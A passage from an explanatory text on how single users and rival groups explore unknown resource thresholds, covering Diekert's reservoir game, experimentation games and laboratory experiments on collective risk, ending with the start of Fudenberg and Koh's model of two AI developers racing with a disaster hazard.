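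Such an error can go unnoticed for a long time. If the remaining fish gather in a few places and crews know where to look, they can catch as much per trip as before while the stock declines. The collapse then surprises everyone, although no threshold was involved and better measurement would have revealed the danger years earlier. Finding out how far this explains the cod collapse would require comparing the managers' pre-1992 estimates with later reconstructions of the stock.

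A stock can recover slowly even if it has no threshold. With fishing stopped, a stock reduced to 1% of carrying capacity needs about 9 years to reach half of carrying capacity if its intrinsic growth rate is 0.5 per year, but 92 years if the rate is 0.05. A stock that kept shrinking without any fishing would be better evidence of depensation, but colder water or a shortage of prey could have the same effect. A threshold that fishing can push the stock across is a reason to fish less beforehand, whereas a change in the sea that fishing cannot influence may be a reason to catch the fish earlier.

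## Several users who share one unknown threshold

In Diekert's game, unlike in the fishery models, a step by any user shows all of them whether a new level is safe. An earlier version of the paper compares the resource to a "magic pie" that is whole again tomorrow if the users do not eat too much of it today. One of its examples is a group of whale-watching boat operators. The whales tolerate the present number of tours, but more tours might drive them away.

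In the reservoir version, N users share a reservoir that holds 1 unit of water and refills completely every year, so one user's draw doesn't reduce the water available to the others next year. As before, users who cross the threshold keep that year's water but lose the reservoir afterward. Each user draws an equal share of the safe level and may also take more. If the extra draw does no harm, the users share the higher safe level equally from the next year.

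### When everyone knows the threshold

Suppose everyone knows the threshold T, a user's yearly benefit is the square root of the water they draw that year, and the discount factor β is 0.8. A constant yearly benefit is then worth five times that benefit in total. If the others each draw their share, T/N, a user can do the same every year, which is worth 5√(T/N), or take all the remaining water at once, which is worth √(1 − (N − 1)T/N).

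With ten users and a threshold at 0.5, keeping to one's share is worth 1.12 and taking the rest is worth 0.74, so staying at the threshold is an equilibrium even without a treaty to enforce it. With a threshold at 0.2, keeping to one's share is worth only 0.71 and taking the rest is worth 0.91. The ten users can preserve the reservoir only if the threshold is at least 0.29, whereas a planner would preserve it for any threshold above 0.04. Diekert proves that the lowest threshold at which users can preserve the reservoir rises with the number of users and falls with their patience. With β = 0.95, ten users can preserve it if the threshold is as low as 0.02.

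Emptying the reservoir is also an equilibrium, wherever the threshold lies, because one user's restraint cannot save it from the others.

### Cautious and aggressive equilibria

When nobody knows the threshold, there is still an *aggressive equilibrium*, in which everyone takes as much as they can. Diekert shows that a *cautious equilibrium* often exists too, in which the users either stay at the safe level or take one joint step and then stay at the new level for good. They take only one step for the same reason a planner does.

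In the cautious equilibrium, each user weighs three effects of drawing a little more:

- The user alone gets the extra water this year.
- All the users share the risk of losing the reservoir.
- If the step succeeds, all the users share the knowledge that the new level is safe.

The private gain and the shared risk push users toward too large a step, while the shared knowledge works the other way.

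Suppose ten users are at a safe level of 0.5, the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and β is still 0.8. Let this year's benefit from a small extra draw be 1. Later years together are worth four times as much as this year, so a planner values the higher safe level at another 4. The planner's total gain of 5 is less than the expected loss of 8 from the added risk, so the planner does not draw more. A single user gets the full immediate benefit of 1, but counts only a tenth of the later gain and a tenth of the loss. The user therefore draws more, because the gain is 1.4 and the expected loss is 0.8.

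Diekert's exact solution for this example gives the total step from a safe level s as

(K − (K + 2β)s)/(3β), where K = N(1 − β) + β.

The users stop experimenting once the safe level reaches K/(K + 2β). For ten users, K is 2.8, and from a safe level of 0.3 they add (2.8 − 4.4 × 0.3)/2.4, or about 0.62. The formula implies that the users together act exactly like a single owner with a discount factor of β/K.

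| Users | Discount factor of a single owner who would act the same way | Total step from 0.3 | Risk of that step | Level at which they stop experimenting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 13% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 21% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 46% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 88% | 0.64 |

The step in the "cautious" equilibrium still has an 88% chance of ruining the reservoir. With twelve or more users, this equilibrium disappears at a safe level of 0.3, and the only one left is to empty the reservoir.

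Rivals explore too much whenever a user's benefit is proportional to a power of the water drawn, such as its square root. Diekert cannot rule out that they explore too little with some other benefit function, but gives a condition under which a larger group always takes a larger total step.

Patience brings rival users much closer to the planner's stopping point in this game. Dividing the reservoir among more users shrinks each one's stake in the later gain and in the loss by the same proportion, so rivals differ from a planner only because of the immediate private gain. With β = 0.99, later years matter so much more than this year that ten users stop at 0.36, close to the planner's 0.34.

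This result depends on the rule that everyone shares a newly proven level after one year. If a user who draws more could instead keep the extra water for good, the ten users would stop only at 0.86 with β = 0.8 and at 0.83 with β = 0.99. Greater patience barely lowers the stopping level because the private gain lasts as long as the shared loss.

### Why a high safe level supports restraint

Rivals, like a planner, take smaller steps when they already have a valuable safe level to lose. In the example with ten users, the outcome depends on where they start:

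- Below 0.20, emptying the reservoir is the only equilibrium.
- From 0.20 to 0.38, the cautious equilibrium has a larger step than the planner would take.
- From 0.38 to 0.64, the planner would stay put, but the users take a step.
- Above 0.64, staying put is an equilibrium, and it is also what the planner would do.

At 0.5, staying there forever would be worth 1.12 to each user. In the cautious equilibrium they add 0.25, which carries a 50% risk, and the expected value falls to 0.82. If they reach 0.75 safely, they have no reason to go further. Diekert notes that staying there is then best for everyone, although the step there was too risky.

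The users can do better if they can respond to what others did in the past. Diekert suggests they could agree on the planner's step and threaten to empty the reservoir the next year if anyone takes more. For ten users at 0.3, the planner's step is worth 0.89 to each, about twice the 0.45 they get from the cautious equilibrium. The most a user can get by breaking the agreement is 0.80, by taking all the remaining water at once, so the threat is just strong enough to deter this.

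This agreement's weakness is that carrying out the threat would hurt everyone. If a user took slightly too much and the reservoir survived, the others would rather forgive the offense than destroy their own water supply. Diekert acknowledges this problem and thinks a contract binding the users for two periods might be enough.

Restraint is harder when past steps may already have crossed the threshold and a collapse could still follow. Diekert treats this danger as an extra yearly hazard, which lowers the effective discount factor β. If the hazard stays at 5% a year, β falls from 0.8 to 0.76. The planner's step from a safe level of 0.3 then grows only from 0.09 to 0.11, but for ten rivals the cautious equilibrium disappears. The fatalism that Liski and Salanié found in a single planner can thus be much stronger among rivals.

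The threat of collapse can leave rivals better off than they would be without it. In Diekert's example, several users share a mine whose shafts may collapse if they dig out too much in one year. Without that danger, each user would dig too fast because the others would take whatever they left. Fear of a collapse can keep them to a lower yearly amount for a while. Once the mine is so depleted that they would dig less than that amount anyway, the threat no longer affects them.

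Rivals also go too fast when the reservoir merely stops refilling after a crossing, a case where a planner would advance in several steps. In Diekert's calculations with discount factors of 0.75 and 0.95, two rivals take a single large step because neither considers the water the other would lose in a deep crossing. They move in stages only if the discount factor β is about 0.998 or higher.

### How much distrust the cautious equilibrium can survive

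The two equilibria create a problem of trust, because a user who expects the others to be aggressive should be aggressive too. Diekert therefore asks how high a probability a user can assign to all the others being aggressive and still do better by being cautious. The table gives the value of each choice for one of ten users at a safe level of 0.7, where being cautious means staying put.

| This user's choice | If the other nine are cautious | If the other nine are aggressive |
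|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.32 | 0.26 |
| Aggressive | 0.61 | 0.32 |

A user gains 0.71 from caution if the others are cautious and loses only about 0.05 if they are aggressive. Caution is therefore the better choice unless the user puts the chance of aggression above 93%. This limit falls to 86% at a safe level of 0.5 and to 68% at 0.3. Diekert concludes that caution is a good choice over a wide range of safe levels, even for a user who puts the chance of aggression at 50%.

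This calculation overstates how robust the cautious equilibrium is, because it assumes that the other nine users are either all cautious or all aggressive, while one aggressive user is enough to destroy the reservoir. Suppose instead that each of the nine may turn aggressive independently, and that aggressive users split whatever the cautious ones leave. Caution is then the better choice only if each user's chance of turning aggressive is below about 17% at a safe level of 0.7, or below about 4% at a safe level of 0.3.

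*Collective Risk-Taking in the Commons* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2019) studies a game in which each user chooses only once how much to draw, and the threshold can be at either of two levels. Cautious equilibria, in which the users aim for the lower level, typically exist alongside dangerous ones, in which they aim for the higher level and risk ruin without making it certain.

Suppose the threshold is at 1 with a probability of 30% and at 0.6 otherwise, and ten users get nothing if they cross it. If each takes 0.06, each is sure to get a benefit of 0.24. If each takes 0.1, the expected benefit is only 0.09 each. But no user can avoid the second outcome alone by taking less, because the other nine still take a total of 0.9, which is above 0.6.

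Users may not even know how many rivals they have. *Group Size and Threshold Uncertainty in Common-Pool Resource Dilemmas* (Brookins and Watts, 2025) includes this uncertainty in a game where each user requests an amount and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds the resource. Suppose the resource is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 1 and benefits are proportional to the amount received. A user who expects N users in all, including itself, should request 1/(N + 1). Five users who correctly expect five will request a total of 0.83. If ten turn up, each expecting five, they will request 1.67 and are certain to get nothing.

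### When only the user who crosses is harmed

After lithium-ion batteries caused fires on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350. Airbus learned from the fires without having any on its own planes. Keller and Rady (2015) use this example to introduce a game in which several players test a technology that may be unreliable.

*A revision game of experimentation on a common threshold* (Chen, 2020) applies this kind of learning to an unknown threshold. Each player can lower an action from time to time to save on running costs. The threshold is in the same place for everyone, but only the player who crosses it suffers a breakdown and leaves the game. The others learn from that breakdown how far they can safely go.

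Players wait because they can learn from whoever goes first whether a step is safe. Suppose two factories with identical machines are each considering the same cut in maintenance. The cut would save 1 a year forever, which is worth 20 at a discount rate of 5%, but it has a 10% chance of going too far and causing a breakdown costing 150. The factory that goes first can expect to gain 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150, or 3. The other can wait a year and copy the cut only if it proves safe, which is worth about 17, so both would prefer to go second.

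If a breakdown costs 200, going first has an expected value of −2, so neither factory will do so. Yet the two together would gain about 15 on average if one of them went first. Here competition leads to too little exploration. For a similar reason, the competing firms in Rob's model build capacity more slowly than a planner would.

In Chen's equilibria, the players lower their actions gradually and, if nobody has a breakdown, approach a final level. They move more slowly when there are more of them. More patient players eventually lower their actions further, the opposite of what happens in Diekert's game, because a breakdown in Chen's game harms the player immediately and the savings come later, whereas Diekert's users get the extra water first and lose the reservoir afterward.

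In general, competition leads to too much exploration when the pioneer keeps the gain and everyone shares the loss, and to too little when the pioneer bears the loss and everyone shares the knowledge.

Many real cases lie between these two. Chen extends the game to breakdowns that also harm the other players, and finds that this externality works against the benefit they get from the information. In the factory example with a breakdown cost of 150, the first cut gives the other factory knowledge worth about 17. If a breakdown would also cost the other factory 171, the added risk cancels this benefit, and the first factory's private choice is right for both. The first factory is too ready to experiment if the damage to the other would be greater than 171, and too reluctant if it would be less.

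Waiting for others works only if users can tell whether the others have tried anything. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2016) studies players who see one another's breakdowns but not one another's actions. The technology is either safe or dangerous for everyone, and each player suffers the losses from its own breakdowns. A year without a breakdown may mean that the technology is safe, or that nobody has used it yet.

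Suppose a player thinks there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a year's use of a dangerous technology causes a breakdown half the time. If the player knows that a rival used it for a year without trouble, the estimated chance of danger falls to 33%. If the player sees no breakdown but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the rival used it, the estimate falls only to 43%. Bonatti and Hörner find that hidden actions lead players to start at different, random times and to form different beliefs. All players do better when they can see one another's actions, because an early start that goes well then encourages others to begin.

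### Unequal users and limits on speed

Diekert assumes identical users but expects larger ones to take more account of the shared risk. The stopping condition supports this, but it also implies that the users with the least to lose decide how far the group goes. Suppose a city has a right to half of the safe level, ten farms have 5% each, and β is again 0.8. The city would stop at 0.43, but a farm would go on until the safe level reached 0.75. If the ten farms acted as a single user, they too would stop at 0.43.

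Differences in beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose one of ten equal users thinks the threshold could be anywhere up to 1.5, while the other nine think it must be below 1. The nine would stop at 0.64, but the optimist would not stop until 0.95. When everyone is free to experiment, the most optimistic member therefore determines how far the group goes.

When losses are private, inequality can help instead. If cutting maintenance would save one factory ten times as much as the other, and a breakdown would still cost 150, the factory with more to save can expect to gain 165 by going first. This gives it good reason to go first even if the other factory copies it for free.

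A speed limit reduces the damage from shared losses without removing the cause. Suppose the ten users at 0.3 can raise their total use by at most 0.1 a year. By Diekert's reasoning, they take three full steps and a shorter last one, and stop at 0.67 instead of 0.92. The total risk drops from 88% to 52%, because a speed limit makes rivals more cautious, just as it does a planner.

A limit on each user's total draw can also remove the aggressive equilibrium. Suppose the safe level is 0.7 and each of ten users can draw at most 0.1 a year. If nine draw the maximum and the tenth keeps to 0.07, total use is 0.97, which has a 10% chance of being safe. Holding back is worth at least 0.37 to the tenth user, compared with 0.32 for drawing the maximum too. The others cannot take the water the tenth user leaves, so the usual argument that restraint saves nothing does not apply.

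Limits that loosen over time are less reassuring. Diekert warns that if the available amount grows, so does the temptation to grab it, and a user who distrusts the others has reason to act first. Slow movement also helps only as far as rivals can observe and respond to one another's choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance at a fixed speed and share the loss from a disaster. They stop at or before a definite level if each immediately sees the other stop, but if detection takes long enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium.

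## Experiments on known and unknown thresholds

The models of shared thresholds assume that people calculate well and expect others to do the same. Experimenters have put real people in similar situations, with small sums of money at stake instead of a reservoir.

### One person and a balloon

The simplest case has no rivals. In the balloon task, which the psychologist Carl Lejuez and colleagues published in 2002, a player earns money with every pump of a simulated balloon. The player can collect the money at any time but loses it if the balloon bursts first. *Harshness and unpredictability during childhood* uses a version with 30 balloons and 5 cents a pump. At each pump, the computer draws a number from 1 to 128 without putting it back, and the balloon bursts when it draws the 1. The chance of a burst is therefore 1/128 on the first pump, 1/127 on the second and 1/126 on the third. The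 balloon thus has a hidden threshold that is equally likely to be at any pump from 1 to 128.

A player who plans to stop after n pumps succeeds with probability (128 − n)/128 and earns 5n(128 − n)/128 cents on average. The best n is 64, half of the range, and the stopping rule gives the same answer for a planner with v(x) = x. *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults* notes that young adults typically pump only about half that often. A player who plans to stop at 32 bursts a quarter of the balloons instead of half, but earns an average of $1.20 per balloon instead of $1.60.

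Someone who valued money in proportion to its cube root would also stop at 32 pumps, but such a strong dislike of risk is hard to believe when each balloon is worth about a dollar. More likely, players stop early because the standard instructions don't tell them the odds. Stopping early also slows their learning, since players who cash in at 32 pumps learn only that the balloon would have burst later.

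A burst in this task costs the participant only the earnings from that balloon, and the next balloon has a new threshold. The results are therefore weak evidence about how people act when they cannot try again after a disaster.

### Why knowing the threshold should matter

Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, predicts that groups will behave very differently depending on whether they know where the threshold is. In his model, countries pay to cut their emissions, and each suffers a large loss if their combined cuts fall below a critical total. The threshold is a minimum level of cuts, and falling short of it is equivalent to emitting too much.

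Suppose the countries know the critical total, and each expects the others to do their share. Each country then does its share too, because it would bring the whole loss on itself by cutting one unit too little. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no country can reach the total alone. The countries are in a *coordination game*, where they all prefer the same equilibrium and only have to agree on it, which a treaty can help them do.

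If nobody knows the critical total, a country that cuts one unit less saves the full cost of that unit and makes disaster only slightly more likely. This usually puts the countries back in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does best by contributing little even though all would be better off if all contributed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect, because the countries can plan for the average loss.

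Barrett uses the model to reinterpret an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. Six players received €40 each and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it. A player who contributed an equal share of the target would keep €20 if the group reached it, while players in a group that contributed nothing would keep €4 each on average. Yet only five of the ten groups reached the target.

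The players could not communicate, which Barrett thinks is almost certainly why so many groups failed. He calculates that a treaty among all six would hold. If one player stayed out, the other five would do best to pay €84 in total and leave the outsider to pay the remaining €36, the most the outsider would pay. The outsider would end up with €4 and the others with €23.20 each. This assumes that the five can commit to paying only €84 before the outsider decides.

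### Ten people and an unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the prediction on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but the pledges were not binding.

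Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew this but faced an uncertain loss of anywhere from €10 to €20. For a third set, the number needed was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the remaining groups faced both uncertainties. After the students had bought their chips, a spinning wheel on the screen determined any unknown values.

With a known threshold, each member ends up with €12.50 if everyone buys 15 chips, and €4 in debt if nobody buys any. (A separate €20 fund ensured that nobody went home with a loss.) With an unknown threshold, a group does best to buy all 200 chips, which guarantees safety and leaves each member with €10. But once the group has bought 100 chips, a further €1 chip lowers the risk of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Even with the €0.05 payment, the buyer loses €0.80 on a chip that is worth €2 to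 the group.

| What was uncertain | Average total proposed | Average pledge per student | Average total bought | Lowest and highest totals | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 14.7 | 151 | 136–159 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 149 | 14.4 | 156 | 152–161 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 15.8 | 77 | 55–107 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 15.5 | 80 | 44–120 | 0 of 10 |

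In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, a single student had bought far fewer chips than pledged. Of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of safety. The other four had chances between 7% and 20%, and all four lost.

Students with an unknown threshold proposed and pledged more than the others but bought about half as many chips. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was unknown, about four in five bought fewer than they had pledged. Their questionnaire answers suggest they used their proposals mainly to encourage others to contribute. All the groups could exchange the same messages, but the messages were reliable only when keeping a promise was also in the sender's interest.

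The students were not entirely selfish. The model predicts that nobody will buy chips when the threshold is uncertain, but only about 30% of students bought none. A slightly larger share bought exactly the ten cheap chips, which cost them very little and helped the group. But if all ten members had stopped there, the group would have had 100 chips, the bottom of the threshold's range, and practically no chance of avoiding the disaster.

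### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

In practice, nobody knows exactly where a threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, therefore asked how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of R chips, one more chip reduces the risk by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. An expensive chip costs the buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 payment. If the others do their share, buying one is worthwhile as long as the range is no wider than 15.8 chips (15/0.95).

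They tested this with three narrower ranges and compared the results with those from 2012. The average threshold was always 150.

| Where the threshold could lie | What the reduced risk from one more chip is worth to the buyer | Average total bought | Total needed for certain safety | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 151 | 150 | 98% |
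| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 154 | 155 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 117 | 160 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 113 | 165 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 77 | 200 | 18% |

When the threshold lay somewhere between 145 and 155 chips, four of the ten groups bought enough to be certain of avoiding disaster, and the other six had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, every group failed, and the best one bought 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised purchases by half but prevented no disasters. Better science or early warning signs might therefore not help groups avoid disaster through cooperation until they locate a threshold quite precisely.

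The limit of 15.8 chips is the loss to each member divided by the net cost of a chip, so it rises with the stakes. If each member stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the limit would be 100 chips, and full cooperation would be an equilibrium even with a range of 100 to 200. The average loss was €15 in both studies, so they don't show whether people facing a much larger loss would cooperate.

### Asking for a share of an unknown amount

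In the early 1990s, David Budescu, Amnon Rapoport and Ramzi Suleiman studied people who take from a common pool instead of paying into one. As in the game that Brookins and Watts analyze, nobody gets anything if the requests add up to more than the pool contains. The main finding, as Bochet and colleagues summarize it, was that players overestimated the size of the pool and requested more when the range of possible sizes was wider.

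Players can have good reason to request more even if they estimate the pool correctly. *The effect of environmental uncertainty on the tragedy of the commons* (Aflaki, 2013) analyzes a general version of this game. Suppose the pool is equally likely to be any size from α to β, and n players value money in proportion to its amount. A formula in Aflaki's 2010 working paper then implies that each should request the larger of α/n and β/(n + 1). The table shows these requests for five players and an average pool size of 500.

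| Possible size of the pool | Planner's total | Risk the planner takes | Five rivals' total | Risk the rivals take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 500 | 500 | 0% | 500 | 0% |
| 455 to 545 | 455 | 0% | 455 | 0% |
| 400 to 600 | 400 | 0% | 500 | 50% |
| 300 to 700 | 350 | 13% | 583 | 71% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 833 | 83% |

When the pool's size is slightly uncertain, the rivals together take only the smallest amount it could contain, as a planner does. The planner keeps to that amount until the range of possible sizes is about 333 units wide, but the rivals, who each bear only a fifth of the group's loss, abandon it at about 91.

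Psychologists have also suggested that players may give too much weight to the top of the range, or assume that a wider range means a larger average. These mistakes could explain larger requests as well as Aflaki's strategic explanation does, but strategy alone would not make players overestimate the pool. Players probably both overestimate the pool and make larger requests for strategic reasons.

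Aflaki also argues that risk and ambiguity can have opposite effects. Suppose five players know that the pool is equally likely to have any size from 0 to 1,000. They request 833 in total. If the upper limit is itself uncertain and could be anywhere from 600 to 1,400, players with an extreme dislike of ambiguity act as if it were 600 and request only 500 in total. They take less as the range of possible upper limits widens, while players who are indifferent to ambiguity take more.

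Experiments on contributions have not found this benefit. In *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, Brañas, Cabrales and colleagues studied a game in which a group's total contribution must reach a threshold. A model in which people plan for the worst case predicted that they would contribute more when the odds were unknown, but ambiguity had no effect in a representative sample of 1,500 people in Spain. In another threshold experiment, conducted in Magdeburg, uncertainty was especially harmful when players also did not know the odds. Groups there coped better if members signaled early that they would contribute and shared the cost fairly. Neither experiment had people take from a pool, so Aflaki's prediction could still hold there, but it has little support so far.

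### Pessimism about other people

In Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2013), *Collective Dangerous Behavior*, three players request amounts from a pool that contains either 6 or 12 units. They know the probability of each size. If the pool probably contains 6, the cautious choice is for each player to ask for 2. If each asks for 4, they all get nothing unless the pool contains 12.

In the experiment, 138 students in Bern, Switzerland, played ten rounds with changing partners. When there was a 30% chance that the pool was the larger one, requesting 2 each would have given everyone 2 for certain, while requesting 4 each would have given them 1.2 on average. Yet only 16 of 110 groups requested exactly 6 in total. No group did so when the chance was 50% or 70%.

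The students also guessed how much their two partners would request in total. Even when the larger pool had only a 30% chance, 63% of the guesses were above 6. A player who expects this has no reason to limit their own request, since the group will exceed the lower limit anyway. The students' requests depended on what they expected of their partners, but not measurably on how much they disliked risk.

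Diekert says it is unclear from the paper whether the students could talk to each other, and suspects that they could not coordinate. In their 2019 paper, however, Bochet and colleagues report a much better result with new data. Partners were again anonymous and changed every round, but the two possible sizes were now 18 and 24.

| Chance of the larger pool | Cautious groups, 2013 | Groups aiming for the larger pool, 2013 | Cautious groups, 2019 | Groups aiming for the larger pool, 2019 |
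|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 9% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 0% | 35% | 38% | 12% |
| 70% | 0% | 64% | 10% | 18% |

How much a player can expect to gain by asking for more can explain much of the difference. In the 2013 game, a player whose partners each ask for 2 can ask for 8. With a 30% chance of the larger pool, this is worth 2.4 on average, more than the 2 from being cautious, so caution is an equilibrium only if the players dislike risk. In the 2019 game, a player whose partners each ask for 6 can ask for 12, which is worth 3.6 on average, much less than a certain 6.

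With a 70% chance of the larger pool, asking for 4 each was worth 2.8 on average in the 2013 experiment, so the groups that gambled were not necessarily making a mistake. In the 2019 experiment, the gamble was worth 5.6 compared with a certain 6. Those groups had the most trouble settling on either outcome, and nearly three quarters of them requested some other total.

### Sharing a stock that grows back

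*Environmental uncertainty in commons dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2018) reviewed experiments like these and found that uncertainty about the resource reduced efficiency in most settings. In *Appropriation behaviour predicted by environmental uncertainty, but not social uncertainty* (Spencer, Bonfrisco and Russell, 2025), 83 pairs of players shared a resource over many rounds. Uncertainty about the resource predicted how much the players took, but uncertainty about their partner did not.

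Experiments with a renewable stock have had more encouraging results. One at Stockholm University gave each of 41 groups of three or four people a stock of 50 units, each worth 5 Swedish kronor once harvested. The players harvested in rounds without knowing when the game would end. They could talk face to face at any time, but wrote down their harvests in private. In about half the groups, the stock's growth dropped from 7 units a round to 1 if the stock fell below 20, and did not recover until the stock was back at 25. In the other groups, growth changed more gradually.

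The best plan for every group, with or without a threshold, was to take 25 units in the first round and 9 in each later round. This plan keeps the stock well above the threshold, so the threshold should not have changed how an efficient group harvested. But groups with a threshold overharvested less and earned more than groups without one. Among groups whose members made agreements and kept them, those with a threshold earned about 86% of the possible total, and those without one earned about 67%.

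The experimenters concluded that the threat made people talk more effectively, which helped them to agree and to understand how the stock grew. Their evidence comes partly from the players' own ratings after the game, and groups that had done well may have remembered their discussions more favorably. The threshold groups were also sometimes too cautious and took too little.

*Avoiding catastrophic collapse in smallscale fisheries through inefficient cooperation* (2023) reports a similar comparison with small-scale fishers in Thailand. Some groups risked a drop in the fish stock's growth if they caught too much, and others did not. The fishers avoided collapse but cooperated inefficiently, so they earned less than they could have.

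Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015) varied the probability of the drop in growth itself, setting it at 10%, 50%, 90% or 100%. The probability did not affect how often groups harvested past the critical level. But groups were more inclined to agree on a harvesting plan at the start when the drop was certain or very likely, and groups that did so were more likely to avoid the drop.

### Why the results differ

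The most important difference is probably that the players in the renewable-stock experiments knew where the threshold was. The players in Stockholm knew that growth would drop at a stock of 20. Schill and colleagues' players did not know whether the drop would happen, but they knew the critical level, so they could still agree to stay above it. Uncertainty about the loss was harmless in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments for the same reason. The encouraging results from renewable stocks therefore do not contradict the failures with an unknown threshold.

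Several other differences make cooperation easier with a renewable stock:

- Players can adjust. After each round in Stockholm, the group learned how much of the stock was left and could discuss what to do next. Barrett and Dannenberg's students bought their chips once and could not respond to a broken pledge.
- Restraint pays. Units left in the stock produce more units to harvest later, whereas money spent on chips is gone.
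- The group starts in safety. Players in Stockholm began with 50 units and could avoid the threshold by taking little. Students who bought no chips were certain to suffer the disaster.

None of these features is enough by itself to prevent failure. Milinski's players had ten rounds and still failed half the time. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could exchange pledges but still failed when the threshold was unknown. The difference between giving and taking cannot explain the failures either, because groups have also failed when taking from a pool of unknown size.

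A better test would combine an unknown threshold with a renewable stock, free discussion and a level that the players already know to be safe. This would resemble Diekert's reservoir, where users who trust each other can agree to stay at the safe level. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups did not start from a known safe level. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, they could be certain of safety only by buying every chip available.

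Even so, whether restraint can last depends on a similar calculation in both settings. A reservoir user compares the gain from a little more water with the added risk multiplied by the user's own loss. A student compares the money saved on one chip with the added risk multiplied by €15. Restraint is easier in both settings when the possible thresholds lie close together and each person has a lot to lose. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, behavior changed sharply at a range of about 16 chips, which is good evidence that people respond to this comparison, at least roughly.

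### From students to states and firms

Barrett and Dannenberg note that eleven of twelve earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds used students. The Spanish sample and the Thai fishers make it less likely that the results are specific to students, but neither study tested the kind of unknown threshold with which the Magdeburg groups failed.

Small payments are less of a problem for testing the theory than they seem, because its predictions depend on the ratio of the loss to the cost of preventing it. Multiplying every payment by a million would leave the limit at 15.8 chips. However, the ratio may be very different for real dangers. A government that expects a catastrophe to destroy most of its country's wealth has far more reason to act than a student who may lose €15. Governments may also doubt that a catastrophe is possible, whereas the students knew that the experimenters would take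 their money.

States and firms also differ from ten anonymous students with equal stakes. There are often fewer of them, and they deal with one another for years, which should make cooperation easier. But some have much more to lose than others, and leaders answer to voters or shareholders, which could make it harder. It is hard to tell from these experiments whether cooperation would be easier or harder overall.

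Unlike the students, states can also change the incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. In their game with a range of 100 to 200 chips, a fine of €0.80 for every chip a member failed to buy would make full cooperation an equilibrium. A fine of more than €0.95 would make buying worthwhile whatever the others did. To collect either fine, the group would need to know how many chips each member had bought, but not where the threshold was.

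## An AI race in which each developer must decide when to stop

AI developers can watch their rivals and react, unlike the students Barrett and Dannenberg studied. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms will push a dangerous technology if each has to decide when to stop.

### Two firms and one frontier

Both firms start at level 0 and advance at the same fixed speed, say one unit a year. Each firm decides only when to stop, and it can never restart. A firm earns more when its own level is higher and less when its rival's is higher.

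A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard λ depends only on the frontier, so a firm that trails adds no danger. At a speed of one unit a year, the hazard per unit of level equals the hazard per year. The danger continues as long as either firm advances. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built. The level at which disaster strikes is an unknown threshold in the sense used so far, and λ is the hazard of crossing it.

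Suppose one firm has stopped and a second is deciding whether to continue. Let G be the proportional gain in the second firm's later profits per unit of further progress. The planner's stopping rule, applied to the second firm's profit alone, implies that it should continue as long as G is greater than λ.

G usually depends on how far the rival has got. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm at level x competes for a prize of e^(βx) a year and wins a share of it that depends on its lead. If its rival is at level y, its share is

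e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The parameter β measures how much progress is worth by itself, and γ measures how strongly a lead attracts customers. With γ = 1, a lead of one unit wins 73% of the prize. One more unit of progress enlarges the prize and also takes customers from the rival, so

G = β + γ × (the rival's share).

Let β = 0.3, γ = 1 and the hazard be 0.2 × e^(0.4x), which starts at 20% a year and rises by about half with each unit of progress.

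### The floor and the ceiling

Fudenberg and Koh use two imaginary rivals to find limits on how far the race can go. One never left level 0. Against this rival, the advancing firm gains less from each step as its lead grows, because fewer customers remain to be won. It would stop when

0.3 + 1/(e^x + 1) = 0.2 × e^(0.4x),

which happens at a level of about 1.91. This is the *floor*. Fudenberg and Koh call it a monopolist's stopping point, but in this example the rival still has 13% of the market at that level.

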